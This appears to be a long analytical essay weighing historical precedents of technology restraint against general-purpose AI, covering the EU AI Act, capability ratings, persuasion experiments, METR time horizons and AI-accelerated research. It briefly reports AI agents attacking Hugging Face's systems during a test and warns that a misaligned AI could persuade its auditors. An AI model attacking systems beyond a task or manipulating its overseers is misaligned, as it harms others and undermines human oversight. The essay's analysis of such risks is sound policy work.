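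A less demanding design could still identify conditions that help restrictions succeed. To study rare diseases, epidemiologists often select patients who have the disease and compare them with similar people who do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 of 20 restricted technologies had only a few producers, compared with 5 of 20 that escaped restriction. The odds of having few producers would be 3 to 1 among the restricted technologies and 1 to 3 among the others, a ninefold difference. This would be evidence that having few producers helps, but not of how often restrictions work. AI Impacts has no comparison group of technologies that people failed to resist, although comparing France with Italy partly provides one for nuclear power.

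Nuclear weapons come closest to having a usable count of attempts. Maas writes that countries undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and Vermeer counts ten states that acquired the weapons. These figures imply that around 70% of the programmes ended without a bomb. The percentage depends heavily on how seriously a country must have considered a programme for it to count. It is also a rate per country, and nuclear weapons were built even though most programmes ended without them. For an AI system that could cause global harm on its own, the relevant question is whether anyone builds it.

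## Evidence on generality: one technology with many uses

Most technologies that people held back had one main use. For example, spraying particles into the stratosphere would cool the planet, and nuclear reactors make electricity. Technologies with uses across the whole economy, such as steam power and electricity, rarely appear on lists of technologies that societies gave up. If AI is one of these, the record of restraint is weaker evidence about AI.

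### Three marks of a general-purpose technology

The standard definition of a general-purpose technology comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992), a working paper that the Journal of Econometrics published in 1995. Such a technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and makes inventors in other industries more productive. The electric motor did all three. For example, once motors were small and cheap, engineers could give each machine its own motor and redesign the factory around the work.

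A simplified version of their model shows why the effect on other inventors matters so much. Let z be the quality of the general technology and t the effort an industry puts into inventing things that use it. If the industry gains z × t and spends t²/2, its net gain is largest when t = z, where it equals z²/2. Doubling z then quadruples the net gain, because the industry has a better tool and also invents more with it. The same happens in every industry that uses the technology.

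*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) checks generative AI, which produces text, images or code, against each mark. Surveys disagree about how many firms use it, but inventors clearly expect it to be widely used. PPC Land reports an OECD count of generative AI patents in more than 21 areas between 2000 and 2023, including 32,780 applications in software, 5,994 in life and medical sciences and 1,420 in banking and finance. Actual use is more concentrated. Baily and colleagues cite data on millions of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, in which programmers and scientists are heavily overrepresented. Occupations that make up 87.6% of American jobs account for roughly their proportionate share of use or less.

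AI passes the test of continued improvement most easily. Baily and colleagues look for cases where the same money buys more, and ignore gains that developers get by spending more. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. A $349 graphics chip performed 0.3 trillion operations a second in 2007, and a $299 one performed 15.1 trillion in 2024.

The evidence on whether AI leads to further invention is mixed. Companies have built coding assistants, robot controllers and agents that handle medical paperwork on top of general models. But in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, Bresnahan (2024) judged that the early commercial uses of AI were narrow, though extremely profitable, and that AI would need new innovations to become a general-purpose technology across many industries. Baily and colleagues call the evidence that generative AI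 qualifies "suggestive", and the OECD reaches a similar view from early data. So AI is probably becoming a general-purpose technology in the economists' sense, but is not fully one yet.

The economists' three criteria for a general-purpose technology leave out the feature that causes regulators the most trouble, which is that a single product can have many uses. Electricity meets all three criteria, but households use it through appliances such as lamps and kettles. Each appliance has one purpose, and an inspector can test whether it does that job without starting a fire. A general-purpose AI model is more like a single appliance that does thousands of jobs on the day it goes on sale.

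### What regulators lose when a product has no fixed purpose

Many safety regulators approve a product for a stated purpose. A drug company applies to sell a medicine for a particular disease, and the regulator weighs its benefits against its side effects for those patients. Hair loss may be an acceptable side effect of a cancer drug but not of a headache pill. The developer of a general model cannot write such an application, because it does not know all the model's uses in advance and often discovers abilities only after training.

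Medicine differs from general-purpose AI less sharply than it seems to, because doctors may prescribe approved drugs for other diseases. Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of prescriptions by American office-based doctors were for unapproved uses. But a trained person still chooses the use, and the regulator has measured what the drug does to a human body at a given dose. Compared with a drug's effects, the danger of a model's answer depends much more on who asks and why.

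Useful and harmful abilities also come from the same weights. A model that can find a security hole for a bank to fix can find the same hole for a thief. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that block suspicious questions or answers. These safeguards work best when the wording reveals the purpose, but the bank's engineer and the thief may type the same sentence.

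Restricting a technology also causes greater losses when it has many uses. In the simplified model, a rule that halved the technology's quality would make every industry lose three quarters of its gain, giving them all a reason to lobby against it. Opponents of AI could face hospitals, banks, film studios and the army at once, whereas opponents of a new reactor faced the electricity companies.

This is a stronger argument against a ban than against a limit on the most capable systems. If a limit lowered quality by 10%, each industry would lose 19% of its gain. CFCs also had many uses, but substitutes existed for most of them, and governments exempted asthma inhalers from the phase-out until manufacturers had an alternative. Last year's AI model is often a substitute for this year's, though a worse one.

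A general product also has no single agency responsible for it. If a hospital, a bank and a school use the same faulty model, each sector's regulator may see a few odd errors and none may recognise a pattern. A hospital inspector also usually can't order the developer to retrain the model. Gates complained about this gap in 2026, saying that no existing agency was designed for AI. Governments can fill it with an agency that covers all sectors, as they did for data protection, but that agency would be new, so they couldn't rely on the record of the old ones.

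### How the EU AI Act changed

European lawmakers met these problems while writing the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In April 2021, the European Commission described AI as "a fast evolving family of technologies", according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021). *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing on the bill, explains that the Commission nevertheless proposed rules for specific uses and the risks of each. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and to allow high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, if the provider met requirements on matters like data quality and human oversight.

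Management Solutions (2021), a consultancy, pointed out that whether a system counted as high-risk depended on its intended purpose, in line with existing product safety law. Under the proposal, the provider set that purpose in its instructions and sales material. This worked well for a company selling a program that sorts job applications. But a company selling a large language model could truthfully say it had no particular purpose in mind, even though a customer might use the model to sort applications.

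National governments were already revising the list of uses by November 2021. A compromise text from the Council of the EU (2021) added systems for insurance and for controlling pollution to the high-risk areas, and removed police crime analytics. Under a new article on general-purpose AI, selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring it under the law, and whoever put it to a regulated use would take on the provider's duties. This kept the law's structure but gave the duties to customers who could not inspect the training or change the weights.

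OpenAI released ChatGPT a year later, and lawmakers moved towards regulating the models themselves. The final Act, in force since August 2024, keeps the rules for uses and adds separate rules for general-purpose AI models. The rules for models began to apply in August 2025. Developers must generally document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. An AI Office in the Commission supervises the models, while national authorities supervise most of the uses.

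Lawmakers needed a way to identify models that carry systemic risk without relying on a list of uses, so they chose the amount of computation used in training. The law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A common estimate of this number is 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens. By this estimate, the largest model, with 405 billion weights, took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. The version with 70 billion weights took about 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it.

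A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, and may argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing one on other grounds, such as its test results or number of business users.

A developer can calculate the measure before training starts, and it is a rough proxy for generality, since models trained with more computing power have tended to be better at many tasks at once. But training keeps getting more efficient. If the computing needed for a given level of ability also halves every eight months, a developer could match a model at the threshold two years later with an eighth of the operations. Baily and colleagues, for example, credit DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, with frontier-level performance at a fraction of the usual cost. By the same rule of thumb, the model it was built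 on took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, a third of the threshold.

A count of training operations also leaves out improvements made after training. Some models give better answers if they compute for longer after receiving a question, and better tools let an agent do more with the same weights. A small model trained only on genetic data could be dangerous in biology while staying far below the threshold. The threshold is a sensible way to choose which models to examine first, but it doesn't reliably identify which ones are safe.

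### Dangerous abilities in more than one field

OpenAI's ratings of its models under its Preparedness Framework show how one line of products can pose dangers in different fields. In the April 2025 version, "High" in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. "High" in cybersecurity means that it could remove bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a larger scale, and "Critical" means, roughly, that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

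| Date | Model | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity |

OpenAI published the first two ratings in the models' system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release, and the third in a post called *Path to Astra*. ChatGPT agent browses websites and completes office tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex writes software. None of the three models was a biology or hacking product. A regulator who spent the autumn of 2025 checking OpenAI's biology safeguards would have needed different experts and different tests by February 2026.

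However, these ratings are a company's judgements of its own products, and the first two were precautions. In July 2025 OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice in the way the biology threshold describes, but it treated the model as High because it could not rule this out. The ratings are therefore stronger evidence that developers must watch several fields at once than that the danger in each field already exists.

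*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test in biology from the same months. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work on tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants laboratory techniques.

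Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it increasingly believed it would have helped them. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and these errors were hard for novices to notice.

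The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but it cannot rule out a moderate one. If two more people with AI had finished, the AI group would have had the higher success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

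Models have improved since Hong and colleagues' trial, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. The result is still useful evidence that a general system is not equally strong at everything. AI seemed to help novices keep cells alive in a dish, which 69% managed with it and 55% without, but novices with and without it asked for the right cloning materials at similar rates. Computer security has fewer physical barriers than laboratory work, because an AI agent can do nearly all the work by typing. Generality makes it hard to predict where a model will be dangerous, but physical skill, materials and equipment still limit what people can do with its answers.

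### The case that AI is normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed defence of precedent in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website. They accept that AI is general but deny that this sets it apart, since they count even electricity and the internet as "normal". They still expect AI to have profound effects, but they also expect people to shape those effects as they did with earlier technologies.

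Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) is that a long chain of events lies between an improvement in a model and any effect on society. Developers first turn the model into a product, then people learn to use it, and organisations and laws change around it, often slowly. The two argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, so individuals, companies and governments have many chances to intervene.

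On this view, nobody needs to list every use of a model in advance, because each use takes place within an institution that has its own rules. A survey of American doctors, for example, found that most use AI, but much of this use is for tasks like transcribing notes, and only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024. A doctor who handed a decision to a chatbot would still be subject to malpractice suits, professional codes and medical device regulation. Existing regulators can therefore apply much of what they know, even if none of them understands the model as a whole.

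Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about misuse in their original essay. When a model is asked to write a persuasive email, the request usually doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can see that the same message has gone to a million people and links to a fake bank page. They therefore want most defences placed downstream of the model. In biology, for example, companies that make DNA to order would check what their customers ask for.

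Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the worry that a model might improve itself until no institution could contain it. They argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, such as what data it may see and which actions need a person's approval, and that a better design does not remove them. They think controlling AI systems this way does not seem particularly hard. Jotwell, a legal review site, adds that this implies new safety laws aimed at catastrophes from far more advanced AI would be premature and would probably address the wrong problems. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning institutions that can react quickly to harms nobody foresaw.

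This is a serious answer to the objection based on AI's many uses. It also explains why electricity, despite its range of uses, never needed a single regulator for everything it powered. It is most convincing for harms that reach people through a hospital, an employer or a bank.

### Where critics think the controls fail

Criminals who misuse AI have no employer, licence or malpractice insurer to restrain them, so the remaining controls are those that protect victims, such as software updates and DNA screening. These have to work against everyone who can use the model. Critics regard biology as the clearest example of this problem. If AI let a beginner make a dangerous pathogen, hospitals' caution in adopting AI would do little to protect people. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that this had not happened by mid-2025, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for now.

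Harm can also arise before deployment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test, when no customer, sector regulator or insurer was involved. Even if the test counts as a deployment, because the agents were running and reached other companies' computers, the only effective point of control was inside the developer, where critics have long wanted more attention. The incident is probably the best single piece of evidence against the claim that harm arises at deployment.

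Narayanan and Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to make business sense. Critics reply that a company competing with others may accept errors to release a product sooner, and that a system could work reliably for years and still fail disastrously once.

Critics also reject the comparison with electricity. They say slow adoption in offices and courts reflects how those institutions work and doesn't show how far AI will eventually go. They also argue that earlier machines helped people carry out their own decisions, while AI can make some of those decisions. And if failed predictions of upheaval always counted against the next one, they say, nobody could recognise a real break with the past. These objections have some merit, but the critics still need direct evidence that AI is such a break.

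The blogger Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. He puts more weight than Narayanan and Kapoor do on AI that improves itself. They barely discussed this in the original essay because they think the outside limits would still hold. They concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve such self-improvement.

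### Two predictions about human limits

Narayanan and Kapoor made their view easier to test by naming two specific tasks. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They thought neither task was like chess, where a computer wins by calculating far more than a person can, and they expected skilled people to be close to the limit of what anyone could predict.

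Alexander objected that human brains evolved on the African savanna, where there was no pressure to forecast as well as possible, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology, and that better AI will also improve the people who use it. This makes their claim harder to refute, because some of AI's progress then counts as human improvement. Chess is a discouraging precedent, because a human working with a computer could beat a computer alone for some years, but eventually the human had nothing to add.

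In 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an online tournament in which people and programs estimate the probabilities of future events. The result is evidence that AI can match good human forecasters, but it does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as worded, which specified trained teams and geopolitical events. Entrants in the Cup compete mostly against individuals, on questions that range beyond geopolitics. A program can also update its forecasts at any hour, and the winner of a single tournament has usually had some luck. A fairer test would compare the best AI with a team of proven forecasters using ordinary software, on several hundred political questions.

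The evidence on persuasion is more detailed. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy before and after a text chat with an AI model or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After the first round, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them.

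| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Another experiment came closer to testing whether AI can make people act against their own interest, which is different from changing their minds about a policy. People who had received a £1 bonus talked to an AI model or a professional canvasser about Save the Children, and could then donate any part of the money. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. This result contradicts the expectation that trained people would keep up with AI in persuasion. The narrower prediction about self-interest remains largely untested, because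 giving a small sum to a good cause is very different from handing one's savings to a fraudster.

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters. The groups that made more checkable claims per conversation were also more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The AI thus won at persuasion by text the way machines win at chess, by doing more in the same time, a similarity that Narayanan and Kapoor had ruled out.

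Other results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's wider argument that an AI's ability differs from its effect. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on a new donation decision was undetectable after about four and a half months. Participants had also agreed to join a paid study and typically chatted for 14 minutes, which few voters would do with a campaign's chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in 2025 that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened.

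Persuasion matters for more than elections, though, because people staff many of the control points on which Narayanan and Kapoor rely. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with the wrong objectives could influence the people who audit it. Auditors would be harder to persuade than survey participants, because they are trained to distrust the system and can check its claims. The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues also suggests that an organisation could reduce the system's persuasiveness to about that of a coached debater by limiting it to short, slow answers during the audit, though the audit would then take longer.

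## Measurements of speed in development, adoption and rule-making

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI largely because offices, courts and hospitals adopt new tools slowly. Whether that leaves enough time depends on how fast AI systems improve, how fast people adopt them, and how fast governments and other institutions respond. The record of correcting problems after they appeared is weaker evidence about AI if its abilities and use both grow much faster than anyone can write rules for it.

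### How METR measures capability

The best-known measure of AI's progress is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) by researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR pays specialists to do a set of tasks and measures each task's length as the average time taken by those who succeed. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and a program can check the result. Each AI model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on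 a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour one.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

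The speed of this growth depends on the period. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's older, smaller set of tasks had given 109 days for the period since 2024. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 205-fold in 35 months, doubling every four and a half months.

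A 12-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone, as METR (2026) clarifies. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do whatever an employee does in 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people who set the times were closer to new hires than to staff who already knew the project. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

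A 50% success rate is a low standard for most employers. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people 12 hours with 50% success, but for 80% success the tasks had to be much shorter, at a little over one hour.

### Where the measurements become unreliable

METR's tasks are nearly too easy to measure the strongest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. For the other 26 it relied on estimates, and its later analysis suggests that about a fifth of such estimates are wrong by more than a factor of four. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon therefore ran from under three hours to over 12.

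In March 2026 METR (2026) reported a mistake in its curve fitting. The calculation penalised steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too flat and the 50% horizons of strong models too long. Correcting this lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The table's values for models before Claude Opus 4.6 predate the correction.

The same analysis found larger uncertainties that no correction can remove. Counting only the tasks METR had never published lowered the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Treating every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed improved the model's record but lowered its horizon from 12 hours to nine, because the curve no longer had to be flat enough to allow for a few failures on easy tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing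 tasks. The figure "at least 16 hours" is therefore better read as the limit of what those tasks can reliably measure than as an estimate of the model's horizon.

Even with a perfect set of tasks, it would be unclear what a doubling of the time horizon means. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth after GPT-4, but it can't explain the growth since early 2025, because the leading models were already past 30 minutes by then.

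In its latest update, METR partly addressed the shortage of long tasks by adding much longer and more open-ended ones for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats figures from The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier trend, since two more doublings after Claude Opus 4.6 would give a horizon of 48 hours.

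The models did worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct answers. This is easy in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, and hard where nobody will know for months whether a decision was right. So the steep trend is well established for checkable tasks, but much less so for the decisions that managers, doctors or officials make.

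### Success on real research work

AI companies have started to publish how well their agents do on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

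In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these figures to argue that METR's time horizon greatly exaggerates what AI can do. He calculates that AI completes real research tasks with 80% success only if they are no longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. An expert who knows a project can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, which would explain some of the gap but still leave a factor of three or four.

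Naam is right about the size of the gap, but a gap provides time only if progress is slow. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at one doubling every four months. His more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

In OpenAI's figures, progress seems faster if an occasional success is enough than if the work must be reliable. Its agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of task they could complete 23% of the time had therefore more than doubled in seven months. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so neither this calculation nor the earlier one is secure.

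That difference matters for safety because an AI agent too unreliable for a bank can still be useful to a thief. The bank needs software that works nearly every time, so a low 80% horizon will slow its adoption of AI, while a thief whose agent breaks into one network in four can try more networks.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

All these trends could steepen if AI speeds up AI research. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement: each model helps build the next, which arrives sooner and helps even more. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and they do not measure how much faster the work gets done.

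For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

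Much of this measurement relies on an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, these factors could not explain why it lasted.

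Anthropic has promised stronger security and internal monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and in August it said it had not reached that threshold. METR's central estimate is close to it. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and the gap between 1.8 and 2 is well within METR's margin of error.

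Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR also depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. Even Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is very worried about the trend, said the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

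The acceleration may also have other explanations. Naam points out that Anthropic spent part of the period catching up with its rivals, which is easier than advancing the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only one such input, training compute. It acknowledged that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the improvement.

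OpenAI's figures show much less acceleration. According to a Russian-language report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, about eleven times the earlier figure of 0.5. Progress has so far become only slightly faster. On OpenAI's version of the same kind of index, it has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI estimates for the overlapping period since late 2024.

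Agents may speed up only some of the work in AI development. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, writes that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. If a researcher spends half her time coding and half planning experiments, instant coding at most doubles what she can do. This helps explain why Anthropic staff could rate themselves 12 times as productive in informal polls while METR estimated that the company was working only twice as fast. METR treated those polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely worded questions.

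AI was probably speeding up well-defined parts of AI research by late 2026. The claim that it had doubled a whole company's progress is plausible but rests heavily on evidence that few people have seen. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop rapid progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

### Users, firms and hours of work

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found in 2010 that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies had spread faster. The average includes poor countries that could not afford a technology for decades, so it is not a forecast of how long American or European firms will take to use AI.

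ChatGPT's growth looks extraordinary beside that figure. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, a year after the launch, and 800 million in October 2025. But the comparison is uneven, because most of ChatGPT's users already owned the equipment they needed, as HCC conceded to Gates, and because the count includes people who use it only once a week.

The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI recently in any part of their business. The share that said yes rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that rate of half a percentage point a month, the share would reach half of all firms in almost five more years, although adoption rarely grows at a constant rate. The wording of the question makes a large difference, as only about 10% of firms said yes to an earlier question about using AI to produce goods or services.

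The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 55% of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, but that workers used it for only 5.7% of their working hours.

Estimates of AI adoption can differ widely and all be right, because they can measure the share of firms, workers or working hours. Suppose a town has nine firms with ten workers each and one firm with 910. Only the large firm uses AI, and half of its staff use it for one hour in a 40-hour week. Then 10% of firms and about 46% of workers use AI, but it is used in only about 1% of all working hours.

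Each measure is also useful for a different part of management. A count of users shows how many people a faulty or manipulative model could reach at once. Hours of work better indicate how much work would stop if a government ordered the model off the market. A survey of firms falls between the two, but it misses employees who use a chatbot without telling anyone.

Spending on AI has grown much faster than the share of firms using it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026. Revenue can grow this fast without many new customers if existing ones use AI far more heavily. The average firm has adopted AI slowly, but the companies that build it are an extreme case of fast adoption. At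 list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than the month before.

### Why rules tend to come late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that makes rules for almost any technology likely to come late. Early on, people can change the technology cheaply but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

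Collingridge advised people to choose technologies and policies that they could easily correct if the choice turned out to be wrong. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. For example, a hospital can drop an AI system that fails if it has kept enough staff who can work without it, but it may have to keep using the system if it has dismissed them.

Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant write about a related "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than law. This happens partly because legislatures, agencies and courts are slow, and partly because drafters usually write laws for the technology they know. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, for example, was based on the assumption that each AI system had an intended purpose. Passing that draft more quickly would have made the mismatch between law and technology worse.

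How long governments took to respond to earlier dangers varied enormously.

| Technology | First clear warning | Working rule | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested medicines (United States) | 1937 | 1938 | Less than a year |
| CFC gases (worldwide) | 1974 | 1989 | 15 years |
| Leaded petrol (United States) | 1924 | 1973 | 49 years |
| General-purpose AI (European Union) | 2019 | 2025 | 6 years |

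In the autumn of 1937, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. By the following June, Congress had required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The deaths had come quickly, their cause was obvious, and Congress already had a bill ready, which it had been considering since 1933. The dangers of leaded petrol were equally visible at first, when five workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery died in October 1924. But the harm to the public was slow and hard to trace, and in 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. Federal rules to reduce lead in petrol came only in 1973, after oil companies and carmakers had built their products around it. The case closely matches Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology's harms become clear only after the technology has become hard to change.

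How long lawmakers took to regulate general-purpose AI depends on which event counts as the first warning. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, about six years after OpenAI decided in February 2019 to hold back its full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, and less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. The European Commission could not fine those developers for another year. Either way, lawmakers have been fairly quick by historical standards. Companies can act faster still, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training in 2026.

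AI also changed far more during its interval than petrol did in 49 years. When lawmakers negotiated the EU's rules for models in 2023, GPT-4 was the leading model and had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. Five days after those rules began to apply, OpenAI released GPT-5, whose horizon was 61 times as long.

### What can change in three years

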